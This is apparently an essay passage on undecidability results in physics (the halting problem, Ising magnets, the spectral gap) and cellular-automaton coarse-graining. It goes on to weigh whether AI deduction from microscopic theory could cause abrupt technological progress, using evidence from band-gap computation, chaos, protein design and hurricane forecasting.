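Anderson, like Laughlin and Pines, relied on examples to argue that people often can't work out macroscopic behaviour from microscopic laws. Other researchers have tried to prove this using the fact that no program can answer certain yes-or-no questions correctly in every case, a result from the theory of computing. If some of these questions concern magnets or other materials, the limit also applies to learning systems, because they are programs.

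### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish on a given input or run forever. Running the program settles this only if it finishes, and even tiny programs can take a very long time. Turing machines are simple model computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. One with five internal states and two symbols halts after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six states halts after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

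In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program halts on a given input. If a program H always gave the right answer, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text. D then runs forever if H's answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer about it. H's answer is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so no such H can exist.

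A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case. The term applies only to problems with infinitely many cases. For any single case, either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" gives the right answer, even if nobody can tell which.

Researchers prove that a question in physics is undecidable by translating every program into a physical system whose behaviour shows whether the program halts. A general method for answering the physical question would then solve the halting problem. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) covers examples from classical mechanics, quantum magnets and supersymmetry (a proposed symmetry between two classes of particle).

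### A computer in the ground state of a magnet

*More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) applies this strategy to the Ising model. It studies the ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy, of an infinite square grid of spins, each 0 or 1, whose interactions repeat from block to block.

One can choose interactions so that the ground state is a correct calculation. For example, give three spins a, b and c the energy

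E = ab − 2ac − 2bc + 3c.

If a and b are both 1, E equals 1 − c, which is lowest when c = 1. If only one of them is 1, E equals c, and if neither is, E equals 3c. Both expressions are lowest when c = 0. In the ground state, c is therefore 1 exactly when a and b are both 1, so the three spins act as an AND gate. Gu and colleagues designed blocks of spins that act as gates and wires on the square grid.

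They built a cellular automaton from these blocks. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. Each layer of blocks computes the next step from the layer above, and a magnetic field along the edge of the grid sets the first row. The ground state therefore contains the automaton's whole history, with one time step per layer. Some cellular automata can run any program.

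To connect the computation to a macroscopic quantity, the researchers added "magnifier" blocks, large patches whose spins are all 1 if a particular cell is 1 and all 0 otherwise. The magnetization, here the fraction of spins equal to 1, then depends almost entirely on how many cells are 1, averaged over all time. In suitable automata this average depends on the result of the computation, because one result can set off unlimited growth and another can prevent it. So no program can calculate the magnetization of every such magnet. With other magnifiers, the same holds for correlations between spins and the number of ground states.

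A magnet with a million layers encodes a million steps of the automaton, so running the automaton for a million steps gives the magnet's ground state. Encoding whether something ever happens in the automaton requires infinitely many layers.

The theorem rules out any law that gives the magnetization of every such magnet in terms of things one can calculate, because that law would itself be a general method, and the theorem rules out all general methods. Gu and colleagues instead conclude that nobody can deduce macroscopic laws for such quantities from the microscopic interactions, which leaves open the possibility that the laws exist.

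Their argument gives a stronger result for individual magnets. For any consistent set of mathematical axioms, at least one magnet of this type has a magnetization that nobody can prove from the axioms. Gu and colleagues suggest that physicists could adopt the value as an extra assumption, based on experiments or finite simulations. The proof covers only the ground state, at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, heat would flip some spins and disrupt some of the gates. Gu and colleagues expect the result to extend to these temperatures but did not prove it.

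### Does a quantum material have an energy gap?

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved a similar result about a common question in physics, whether a quantum material has a spectral gap. The spectral gap is the energy difference between the material's ground state and the next state up. If there is a gap, distant parts of the material are usually almost independent of each other. Phase transitions at absolute zero occur where the gap closes.

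The material in the proof is an L × L grid of particles, each with the same finite number of possible states and the same interactions with its neighbours. It is "gapped" if it has a single ground state and the gap between the ground state energy and the next lowest energy stays above some fixed value for all large enough L. It is "gapless" if the energies above the ground state become continuous as L goes to infinity. For every whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues construct a material that is gapped if a certain Turing machine halts on input n and gapless if it runs forever. The construction has four parts.

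1. The number n enters as an angle in the interactions. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, and 0.1101 in binary is 13/16, so the angle is 13/16 of a full turn. A standard quantum algorithm reads the digits back from the angle and supplies them to the machine.
2. The ground state contains every step of the computation at once, as a quantum superposition in which each step has its own clock reading. An extra interaction raises the energy if the machine halts.
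3. For a single machine, this extra energy shrinks to zero as the grid grows. The researchers therefore added a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes, with a copy of the machine along one edge of each. If the machine halts, the number of squares large enough to contain the whole computation grows in proportion to L², and the total energy goes to infinity. If it never halts, the total stays below zero.
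4. Each particle also has a spare state. The energy is zero if all particles are in their spare states, and mixing spare and ordinary states costs at least 1. The ordinary states also include a known gapless material, whose energies add to those of the machines. If the machine halts, all these energies rise far above zero and leave the spare state alone at the bottom, with a gap of at least 1. If it never halts, a continuous range of energies begins at or below zero, and the material is gapless.

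When the machine halts, the material looks gapless until L is large enough for the squares to hold the whole computation. A gap of 1 then appears suddenly. No program can calculate this value of L for every set of interactions, so extrapolating from smaller grids can fail without warning.

Johannes Bausch, Angelo Lucia and two of the original researchers extended the result to chains of particles in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018). Their chains are gapless if the machine halts, the reverse of the original result.

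### Do the theorems matter for real materials?

Real materials are finite, and for any finite number of particles a computer can in principle calculate the gap to any accuracy. Gu and colleagues reply that physicists rely on infinite limits to understand finite matter. This works for ordinary magnets, which approach the limit steadily as they get larger. The materials described by Cubitt and colleagues don't approach it steadily, so the limit may be irrelevant to any sample that could exist.

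The sudden change with size is a more practical concern than undecidability. A simulation 20 atoms wide would not show a gap that appeared only at widths of 1,000 atoms or more, even though a one-centimetre crystal would have it.

Simulations of limited size give conflicting evidence about whether a well-known magnet, the spin-1/2 kagome antiferromagnet, has a spectral gap. Large simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence of a gap, but simulations on infinitely long cylinders in 2017 showed signs that there is none. The question is still open, although nobody has shown that this magnet encodes a computation.

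Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, found a way to get reliable upper bounds on the bulk gap without extrapolating. The bulk gap excludes effects at the edges. If it is at least γ, any local disturbance of the ground state must raise the energy by at least γ times a measure of how much the disturbance changes the state. This restricts the average values that measurements on a small patch can have. If no set of values meets all the restrictions, the gap must be smaller than γ. With patches of up to 45 sites, they showed that the gap of the infinite kagome magnet is at most 0.94J, where J is the strength of the interaction between neighbours. Apart from possible rounding errors in the calculation, this bound holds however large the magnet is, but it does not settle whether the gap is zero.

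The program from Xu and colleagues gives upper bounds that approach the bulk gap of any material of this general type. They also proved that no program can do the same with lower bounds, and that none can calculate in general how much computation an upper bound of a given accuracy will take.

Another objection is that the materials in the proofs are contrived. Cubitt and colleagues call their own models "highly artificial", and the number of states per particle is so large that they did not estimate it. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that the one-dimensional version is fragile. In that version, marker states divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the machine. If the machine halts, every segment long enough for the whole computation lowers the energy slightly, and in an infinite chain these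 reductions add up without limit.

But the reduction is at most 2^(−2^w) for a segment of w particles, which is about 10⁻⁵ for w = 4 and 2×10⁻¹⁰ for w = 5. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia gave each marker a small extra energy ε. If ε is one millionth, a segment of five or more particles adds more energy than it removes. Longer computations then have no effect on the gap, and a computer can check the short chains one by one. The same is true for any ε above zero, although a smaller ε means checking longer chains.

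This makes one family of materials decidable, but the general problem remains undecidable because the original family is still among the possible inputs. It is nevertheless good evidence that this particular behaviour won't be found in nature, where small extra interactions are always present. Xu and colleagues report that their own construction is similarly fragile, and that nobody knows whether a stable one exists.

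A theorem about all materials also does not show for which ones the gap problem is hard. Mathematicians have completely solved the problem for one simple class of chains, in which each particle has two states and the ground state minimizes every interaction separately. Cubitt and colleagues' proof implies that for some particular materials nobody can prove or disprove from the usual axioms of mathematics that a gap exists, but their methods cannot identify such a material.

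### From the halting problem to strong emergence

Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025), in *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, also use the halting problem to defend strong emergence, the view that some macroscopic facts do not follow from the parts. They assume that the universe works like a computer and can perform only a finite number of steps in its lifetime. Some programs halt only after more steps than that, so nobody inside the universe could learn that these programs halt by running them.

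Someone might still be able to check the answer. The 2021 paper "MIP* = RE", by Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues, proved that a questioner with modest computing power could question far more powerful provers and become almost certain that a program halts. The provers must share entangled quantum particles and be unable to communicate. How long the questioning takes does not depend on how long the program runs.

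Murialdo and colleagues compare this to a blind person who wants to know whether two marbles that feel identical have different colours. The blind person secretly swaps them or leaves them in place, then asks a sighted person which is which. Someone who was guessing would have about a one in a trillion chance of answering correctly 40 times in a row.

A robot could question the provers and move only if the check succeeded. Its movement would then depend on a fact that nobody in the universe could derive from the parts.

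The argument depends on six conditions, the last of which is that such an answer can arise inside the universe without outside help. Murialdo and colleagues argue only that this is plausible. They imagine that a sufficiently complex brain or machine might acquire the ability to give correct answers. They also propose a test that could give people evidence they are not Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance from drifting matter. Neither the scenario nor the test shows that anything can answer halting questions beyond the universe's computing capacity. If the universe computes each state from the last, it is hard to see where such an ability could come from. Murialdo and colleagues accept that if all six conditions held, one could instead conclude that the universe is not the kind of computer they assume.

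A further problem with the robot example is that the robot's movement follows step by step from its program and the messages it receives, so the robot can move without anything working out whether the other program halts. Murialdo and colleagues also use a weaker definition of strong emergence than usual, which allows the answer to follow logically from the rules if deriving it takes more steps than the universe could carry out. This limit on resources gives no reason to think that new laws appear at larger scales.

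### Wolfram's argument about AI

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer. Anyone can find the state of a cellular automaton after a million steps by running it that long. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome faster than running it. A question about unlimited time may be undecidable. *Statistical Mechanics of Surjective Cellular Automata* (2013) notes that no program can decide whether an arbitrary two-dimensional automaton is reversible.

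It is hard to tell by looking whether a process is irreducible. In the automaton called rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. From a random start, the pattern keeps looking random. But after 2ᵏ steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 2ᵏ places away was 1 at the start. Finding its state after 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps therefore takes a single comparison.

Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many processes have no such shortcut and that AI cannot provide one. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that the computations in natural systems, people and AI are at most equally sophisticated. If so, an AI can't systematically predict a system's behavior faster than the system produces it. The principle is a hypothesis, although the undecidability of the halting problem shows that something like it holds for questions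 about what a system does over unlimited time.

Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million runs of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide. Given the first half of a run, the network continued the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. This result adds little to the argument, because the failure of one small network cannot rule out a shortcut.

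Computational irreducibility still leaves room for macroscopic laws. Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that can be predicted with limited effort, and that AI could help find them. The diffusion equation describes one such pocket, since it predicts the density of many random walkers without tracking any of them.

### An exact law for a complicated automaton

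In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, searched for such pockets in the 256 simplest cellular automata, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and its next state depends only on itself and its two nearest neighbours. One of them, rule 146, produces patterns that look random and may be irreducible, though nobody has proved it. The table gives the new state of the middle cell for each group of three cells under rule 146 and the much simpler rule 128.

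| Cell and neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with one coarse cell, which is 1 if the block is 111 and 0 otherwise. They compared the blocks every three steps. Here is a short run of rule 146, with all cells outside the table starting at 0.

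| Step | Blocks | Coarse cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 100 011 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 010 101 111 100 000 | |
| 3 | 000 000 111 010 000 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The coarse cells have followed rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1. This always happens, because under rule 146 three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. Each of the three must have come from 111, 100 or 001. If the first came from 100, the second group begins with 00 and must be 001. The third group then begins with 01, and no such group gives a 1. If the first came from 001, the second group begins with 01, which also fails. The first must therefore have come from 111, and then so must the other two. The five 1s must in turn have come from seven, and the seven from nine. So a block is 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111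 at the start.

The coarse law is exact even though small changes in the cells can have effects that spread without limit. For example, changing a block from 010 to 000 can alter the fine pattern far away and much later, but it does not change any coarse cell.

The law also predicts very little. From a random start, one block in 8 is 111. The fraction falls to one in 512 after one coarse step and one in 32,768 after two. The coarse picture is soon almost empty, while the random-looking pattern continues in the original cells. A more useful law would predict something about that pattern, such as the fraction of cells that are 1.

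Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 proven able to run any program, and its simplest coarse version is trivial. The sequence 01010 can occur at the start but never afterwards, so a coarse cell that records whether the sequence is present is always 0 after the start.

A longer follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better example, an automaton with 14 states per cell that can imitate every other cellular automaton. When the gaps in its rule table are filled in a particular way, grouping the cells in pairs gives a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. This coarse version represents three kinds of permanent structure and leaves out everything else. An irreducible system can therefore have predictable large-scale features that are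 more than an accident of the starting state, although in this example they are still very simple.

They accepted only exact coarse rules, because these automata have no natural way to make an error small. Most macroscopic laws in physics are approximate, so this standard is stricter than the one physicists usually apply.

### What a learning system can still do

No amount of training or computing power would let a program decide, for every quantum material, whether it has a spectral gap. However, the theorems rule out only a program that always answers and is always right. They do not rule out one that is right about the materials people care about and sometimes gives no answer.

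For the same reason, a failed search does not show that there is no law. Israeli and Goldenfeld don't know whether their 16 failures reflect a real obstacle or limited computing power. They tried all 65,534 ways to assign a 0 or 1 to each possible block of four cells, not counting the two that give every block the same value. For blocks of six cells there are about 2×10¹⁹ ways, but checking one takes only 262,144 short runs, one for each starting arrangement of three neighbouring blocks. A learning system is well suited to this problem because it can propose many assignments and a simple program can reject the wrong ones.

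Extrapolating to larger systems, as Mengyi Chen and colleagues did for their alloy, is riskier. It is reasonable for an alloy with ordinary short-range forces, but it assumes that no new behavior appears at the larger size. The spectral-gap theorem shows that no general test can guarantee this from the microscopic rules. The assumption needs support from a proof, a certified bound or an experiment for the particular system.

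Such a proof can exist even for parts that can compute, such as colliding spheres. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described how hard balls that bounce off each other and off fixed walls can carry out any computation if they are aimed perfectly. With unlimited space, no program could predict the eventual fate of every such arrangement. Deng, Hani and Ma could still derive the equations of a dilute gas because their theorem predicts only averages and assumes random starting positions, which are extremely unlikely to form a working computer.

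## What this ability would mean for jumps in AI capability

An AI that could reliably work out how at least some materials behave might need far fewer laboratory experiments. Some writers on the future of AI think technology could then advance suddenly.

### The argument for abrupt progress

The argument has five steps.

1. Physicists already know the microscopic theory that governs ordinary matter, including almost everything engineers build with.
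2. This theory determines how materials, molecules and devices behave.
3. A capable enough AI could deduce that behaviour with an affordable amount of computation.
4. It could then test its designs by calculation, so the pace of research would depend on computing power instead of laboratory work.
5. People can add computing power and improve algorithms much faster than they can speed up experiments, so progress could be abrupt.

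Few physicists would dispute the first two steps, and even Anderson accepted them. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) connected to a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis. A reader's comment at the newsletter Understanding AI cites this claim as overstating what intelligence alone can do. The claim also concerns inferring fundamental laws from observations, which is the opposite of deriving macroscopic laws from microscopic theory, and an AI with access to a physics textbook doesn't need to do that.

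Yudkowsky's appeal to protein folding is more relevant. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he recalls that critics used to ask how anyone could know that even a superintelligence could predict a protein's folded shape. He says people have asked this less often since AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence.

This is a fair point against experts who are too confident that a problem is intractable. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about 50 years, rather than deducing shapes from quantum mechanics. It also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. Experiments and evolution had already supplied much of the information. AlphaFold shows that predictions can improve suddenly, but it is weak evidence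 for the third step.

Other forecasts of abrupt progress depend less on deduction. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI objects that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but have rarely estimated how difficult any particular technology would be for AI to develop.

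### What a band gap costs to compute

Computational physics gives good reasons to doubt the third step. One example involves the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. Someone might give an AI the composition and crystal structure of an unfamiliar material and ask for its band gap to within 1%.

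An exact calculation is hopeless. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. On a grid with 10 points in each direction, describing their quantum state takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. DFT's running time grows roughly as N³, where N is the number of electrons. A method called GW treats the interactions between electrons more accurately, but its running time grows as N⁴. The table assumes that DFT takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and that GW takes N times as long.

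| Electrons | DFT (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

With a thousand times the computing power, DFT can handle only ten times as many electrons in the same time, and GW fewer than six times as many.

Small systems can also be hard to calculate accurately. A perfect diamond crystal repeats a unit of two atoms, so N is small, yet in a 2006 comparison a careful GW calculation still got diamond's band gap wrong by about 8%. The errors were 7% for calcium oxide and 11% for zinc oxide. The simplest kind of DFT often gives half the true band gap or less. Removing errors like these requires a better approximation rather than more computing power, and one that is both accurate and practical to compute may not exist for every material.

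Newer methods have weakened the objection about size. A learned force field adds up local energies, so its computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms. A system 100 times larger takes 100 times as long, whereas DFT would take a million times as long. Researchers have also shown that they can avoid some of DFT's errors by training force fields and functionals on more accurate calculations.

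The objection about accuracy is still serious. The usual learned force fields don't represent electrons, so they can't predict a band gap. The two networks trained on quantum Monte Carlo data for hydrogen predict critical-point temperatures that differ by 400 K.

### Chaos and missing information

Even a perfect method could not give the band gap of a particular block of silicon from the laws of physics alone. The AI would also need measurements of the block's temperature, pressure and impurities, and of whether its atoms form a regular crystal.

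Measurements are never perfect, and in a chaotic system this matters a great deal. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. They wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group. In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ₀ grows as δ₀exp(λt), where λ is the growth rate. If a forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time

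t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Forecast length grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurements bring small gains. If errors double every day, measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. An error the size of an atom grows to a metre in 33 doublings, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out perfect measurements at the atomic scale.

Heninger and Johnson's main example is the weather. They wrote that after about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate. That limit may already have moved. *DaYu-TC* (2026), a paper on forecasting tropical cyclones, cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues whose title says that operational forecasts "can be extended beyond a 10-day lead time". Washenko reports in *Google open-sources an AI model* (2026) that Google DeepMind's WeatherNext forecasts storms 15 days ahead, although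 those forecasts may not be much use by the last day. A gain of a few days is compatible with the formula, which predicts diminishing returns rather than a fixed limit.

Chaos is less of an obstacle to macroscopic laws. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable, and that this can make a coarse-grained model possible. For example, the motion of colliding spheres is chaotic, but Deng, Hani and Ma still derived the equations for the spheres' average flow.

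The difficult systems are those whose statistics also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Heninger and Johnson write that if a neuron behaved like this, no model with a few variables per neuron would be good enough, and a simulation of the brain might have to include individual proteins. This resembles computational irreducibility, but missing information is as much of a problem here as the lack of a shortcut.

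None of these limits shows how much room for improvement is left. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala points out that prediction can have real limits that people are still far from reaching, and concludes that AI might still gain major abilities in a fairly short time.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, disputes the fourth step. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same. It often helps little, because cells grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and being cleverer would not give them the data, except perhaps by helping them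 build a bigger accelerator sooner.

Amodei nevertheless expects very fast progress, because he thinks AI will do the whole of a biologist's job, including designing and directing experiments and inventing new ways to measure things. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His best evidence is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the natural system behind it, found in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

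Amodei describes his predictions as educated guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI. Still, his account shows that research could speed up a great deal even if the third step is false. He predicts changes over five to ten years and rejects the idea that AI would transform the world in seconds or days.

The time spent on experiments also depends on whether designers trust their predictions enough to skip testing. Suppose a device needs 20 new components, and each design works with the same probability, independently of the others. Engineers can build the whole device without testing any components first, or they can test the components one after another, redesigning each until it works. Each test takes a week.

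| Chance that a component works | Chance that the untested device works | Average time to test every component |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 25 weeks |
| 90% | 12% | 22 weeks |
| 95% | 36% | 21 weeks |
| 99% | 82% | 20 weeks |

As long as engineers test everything, better predictions save them only five weeks. But at 99% they could reasonably build the device straight away and save most of the 20 weeks. Real failures would not be independent, since one flaw in a theory can affect many components, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

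This seems the most plausible way for a jump to happen. In a later essay, quoted by Lockwood, Amodei describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities. A smooth increase in the accuracy of predictions could still cause an abrupt change in what people or AI systems can build.

### Choosing designs that are easy to predict

Predicting the band gap of any material to within 1% is a very high standard. A designer needs only one material that works, and can avoid those that are hard to calculate. Physicists who screen materials already run a quick, rough calculation on thousands of candidates, discard most, and use slower, more accurate methods on the rest. If each round discards 90%, three rounds reduce 10,000 candidates to ten, which a laboratory can make and measure. The calculations only need to be accurate enough to keep some good candidates on the list.

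Designers can also choose systems that obey a simple macroscopic law. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation for the speed gained by a rocket is

v = u ln(M/m),

where u is the speed of the exhaust, M is the mass with fuel and m is the mass without it. To escape the Earth's gravity, a rocket needs to gain at least 11.2 km/s. If it burns hydrogen and oxygen, with an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s, it must weigh 12 times as much with fuel as without. With gunpowder, at about 1 km/s, it would have to weigh roughly 70,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which kind of fuel would work without calculating how the flame behaved in detail.

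Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that a list of failed attempts might look much worse. Also, after the correct prediction that a rocket could reach space, most of the engineering still had to be done, and it took another 41 years for one to get there.

Fast control can sometimes replace prediction. Another comment at Understanding AI mentions the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, which is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds. Simple but very fast control systems hold it in place by correcting small deviations before they grow. An AI that designs such a system needs to predict the plasma's behavior only until the next correction.

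*AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* applies similar reasoning to atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by placing each atom or molecule precisely. It describes the physical principles as straightforward but the chain of required developments as long, starting with protein engineering and continuing through several generations of materials and devices. It predicts that design will be the bottleneck and that AI will determine the pace of progress. But if engineers need each generation of tools to make the next, even perfect designs would take time to build.

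The freedom to choose systems that are easier to calculate is greatest for devices and smallest for medicine, since doctors have to work with the human body as it is. Choosing only such systems would also exclude some of the most valuable materials, such as superconductors that work at relatively high temperatures. Their properties come from strong interactions between electrons, which the usual approximations handle badly. Better deduction would probably bring sudden progress in some technologies and leave others almost unchanged.

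### Mathematics, proteins and hurricanes

AI's most dramatic advances of 2026, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, were in mathematics, which needs no experiments. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported that major AI gains had come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics, because progress in biology depends on laboratory work.

This fits both the argument for abrupt progress and Amodei's view of experiments. However, mathematics also has the advantage that a proof checker can verify with certainty whether an answer is right. A calculation of a material's properties can be free of mistakes and still give the wrong answer because of an approximation. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI could help with derivations like Deng, Hani and Ma's, but weaker evidence that it could replace measurements.

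Designing new proteins is a more direct test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) attached to their target, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported 19%.

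About eight designs fail for every one that works, so laboratory tests are still necessary, but not many are needed. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of working, testing 20 gives a 90% chance that at least one works, and a laboratory can test them all at the same time. Changing existing proteins succeeded more often. In a second experiment, 70% of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies) attached to their targets, and 66% of 272 altered fragments of therapeutic antibodies still did. But attaching to a target is only the first thing a drug must do, and the later tests in animals and people take much longer.

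Computer tests of such designs are a poor substitute for lab tests. On the MotifBench benchmark, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but these criteria were only computational. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer-only evaluations of protein models are "often of limited value".

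Hurricane forecasting has improved more suddenly. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that before Hurricane Isaias reached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. According to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026), the model's five-day forecasts of where storms would go were up to 30% better than those of the US National Hurricane Center. Lowry, a meteorologist, told Meszaros that AI models improve as much in a year as earlier models did in a decade or more. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a benefit of up to an extra day of warning.

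DeepMind's model learned all of this from patterns in thousands of past storms and in atmospheric data, rather than deducing it from the physics of air molecules or even the equations of fluid flow. *WeatherNext 3* notes that the leading AI weather models had trained only on "analysis" data, and so inherited any biases in them. These data are reconstructions of past weather that combine measurements with a conventional, physics-based forecast, so some physics does get into the models through the training data.

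The models are less good at predicting how strong a storm will become. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts, Lowry reports, and a European AI model did worse than assuming average conditions until its developers devised a correction.

Weather is unusually good for this kind of learning because the task stays the same and the right answer arrives within days. Sotala cites research that explains the skill of human forecasters in the same way. The hurricane model shows that predictions can improve suddenly without deduction if people have already collected a large archive. One way to anticipate such jumps is to look for archives that nobody has yet used well. Deduction from microscopic theory would make the most difference where there is no archive, such as for a class of materials that nobody has made.

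### Early warning signs

If AI got a rising share of blind predictions right, across many properties and materials, that would be a warning sign that the third step of the argument was becoming true. For each prediction, researchers would give an AI the microscopic theory and the composition of a material, but no measurements of its large-scale behaviour. They would record its answer, with a margin of error, before a laboratory measured the property for the first time.

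One correct prediction means little. For example, even the best learned force field came no closer to locating water's second critical point than extrapolation from measurements did. A fair test should therefore compare each prediction with what people can already predict from existing data.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a small OpenAI test of this general kind. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that they had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It can't have memorised the answers, but it can draw on everything biologists have published, so a high score would show good scientific judgement rather than deduction from microscopic theory.

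Bio-Probe is also too small to reveal a trend. If a guess had a 50% chance of being right on each question, someone guessing would get at least 15 of the 21 right about 4% of the time. To be reasonably sure of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% correct, researchers would need about 80 predictions from each model.

If predictions improve only for materials similar to those already measured, the AI is probably relying on archived data. Improvement on unfamiliar materials would be much stronger evidence of deduction. Researchers should also record how much computing each prediction takes, because a correct answer that takes a supercomputer a year would hardly speed up research.

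Tracking how fast new products appear could give a warning too late. In the 20-component example, development time hardly changes while designers still test everything, then falls suddenly when they stop. The reliability of individual predictions rises earlier, so it is a better measure.

Tests on released models could also miss the change. On MotifBench, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion's 27.8%, while OpenAI's internal model had already reached 43.7%. Developers would therefore need to run blind tests on their internal models and publish the results to provide an early warning.
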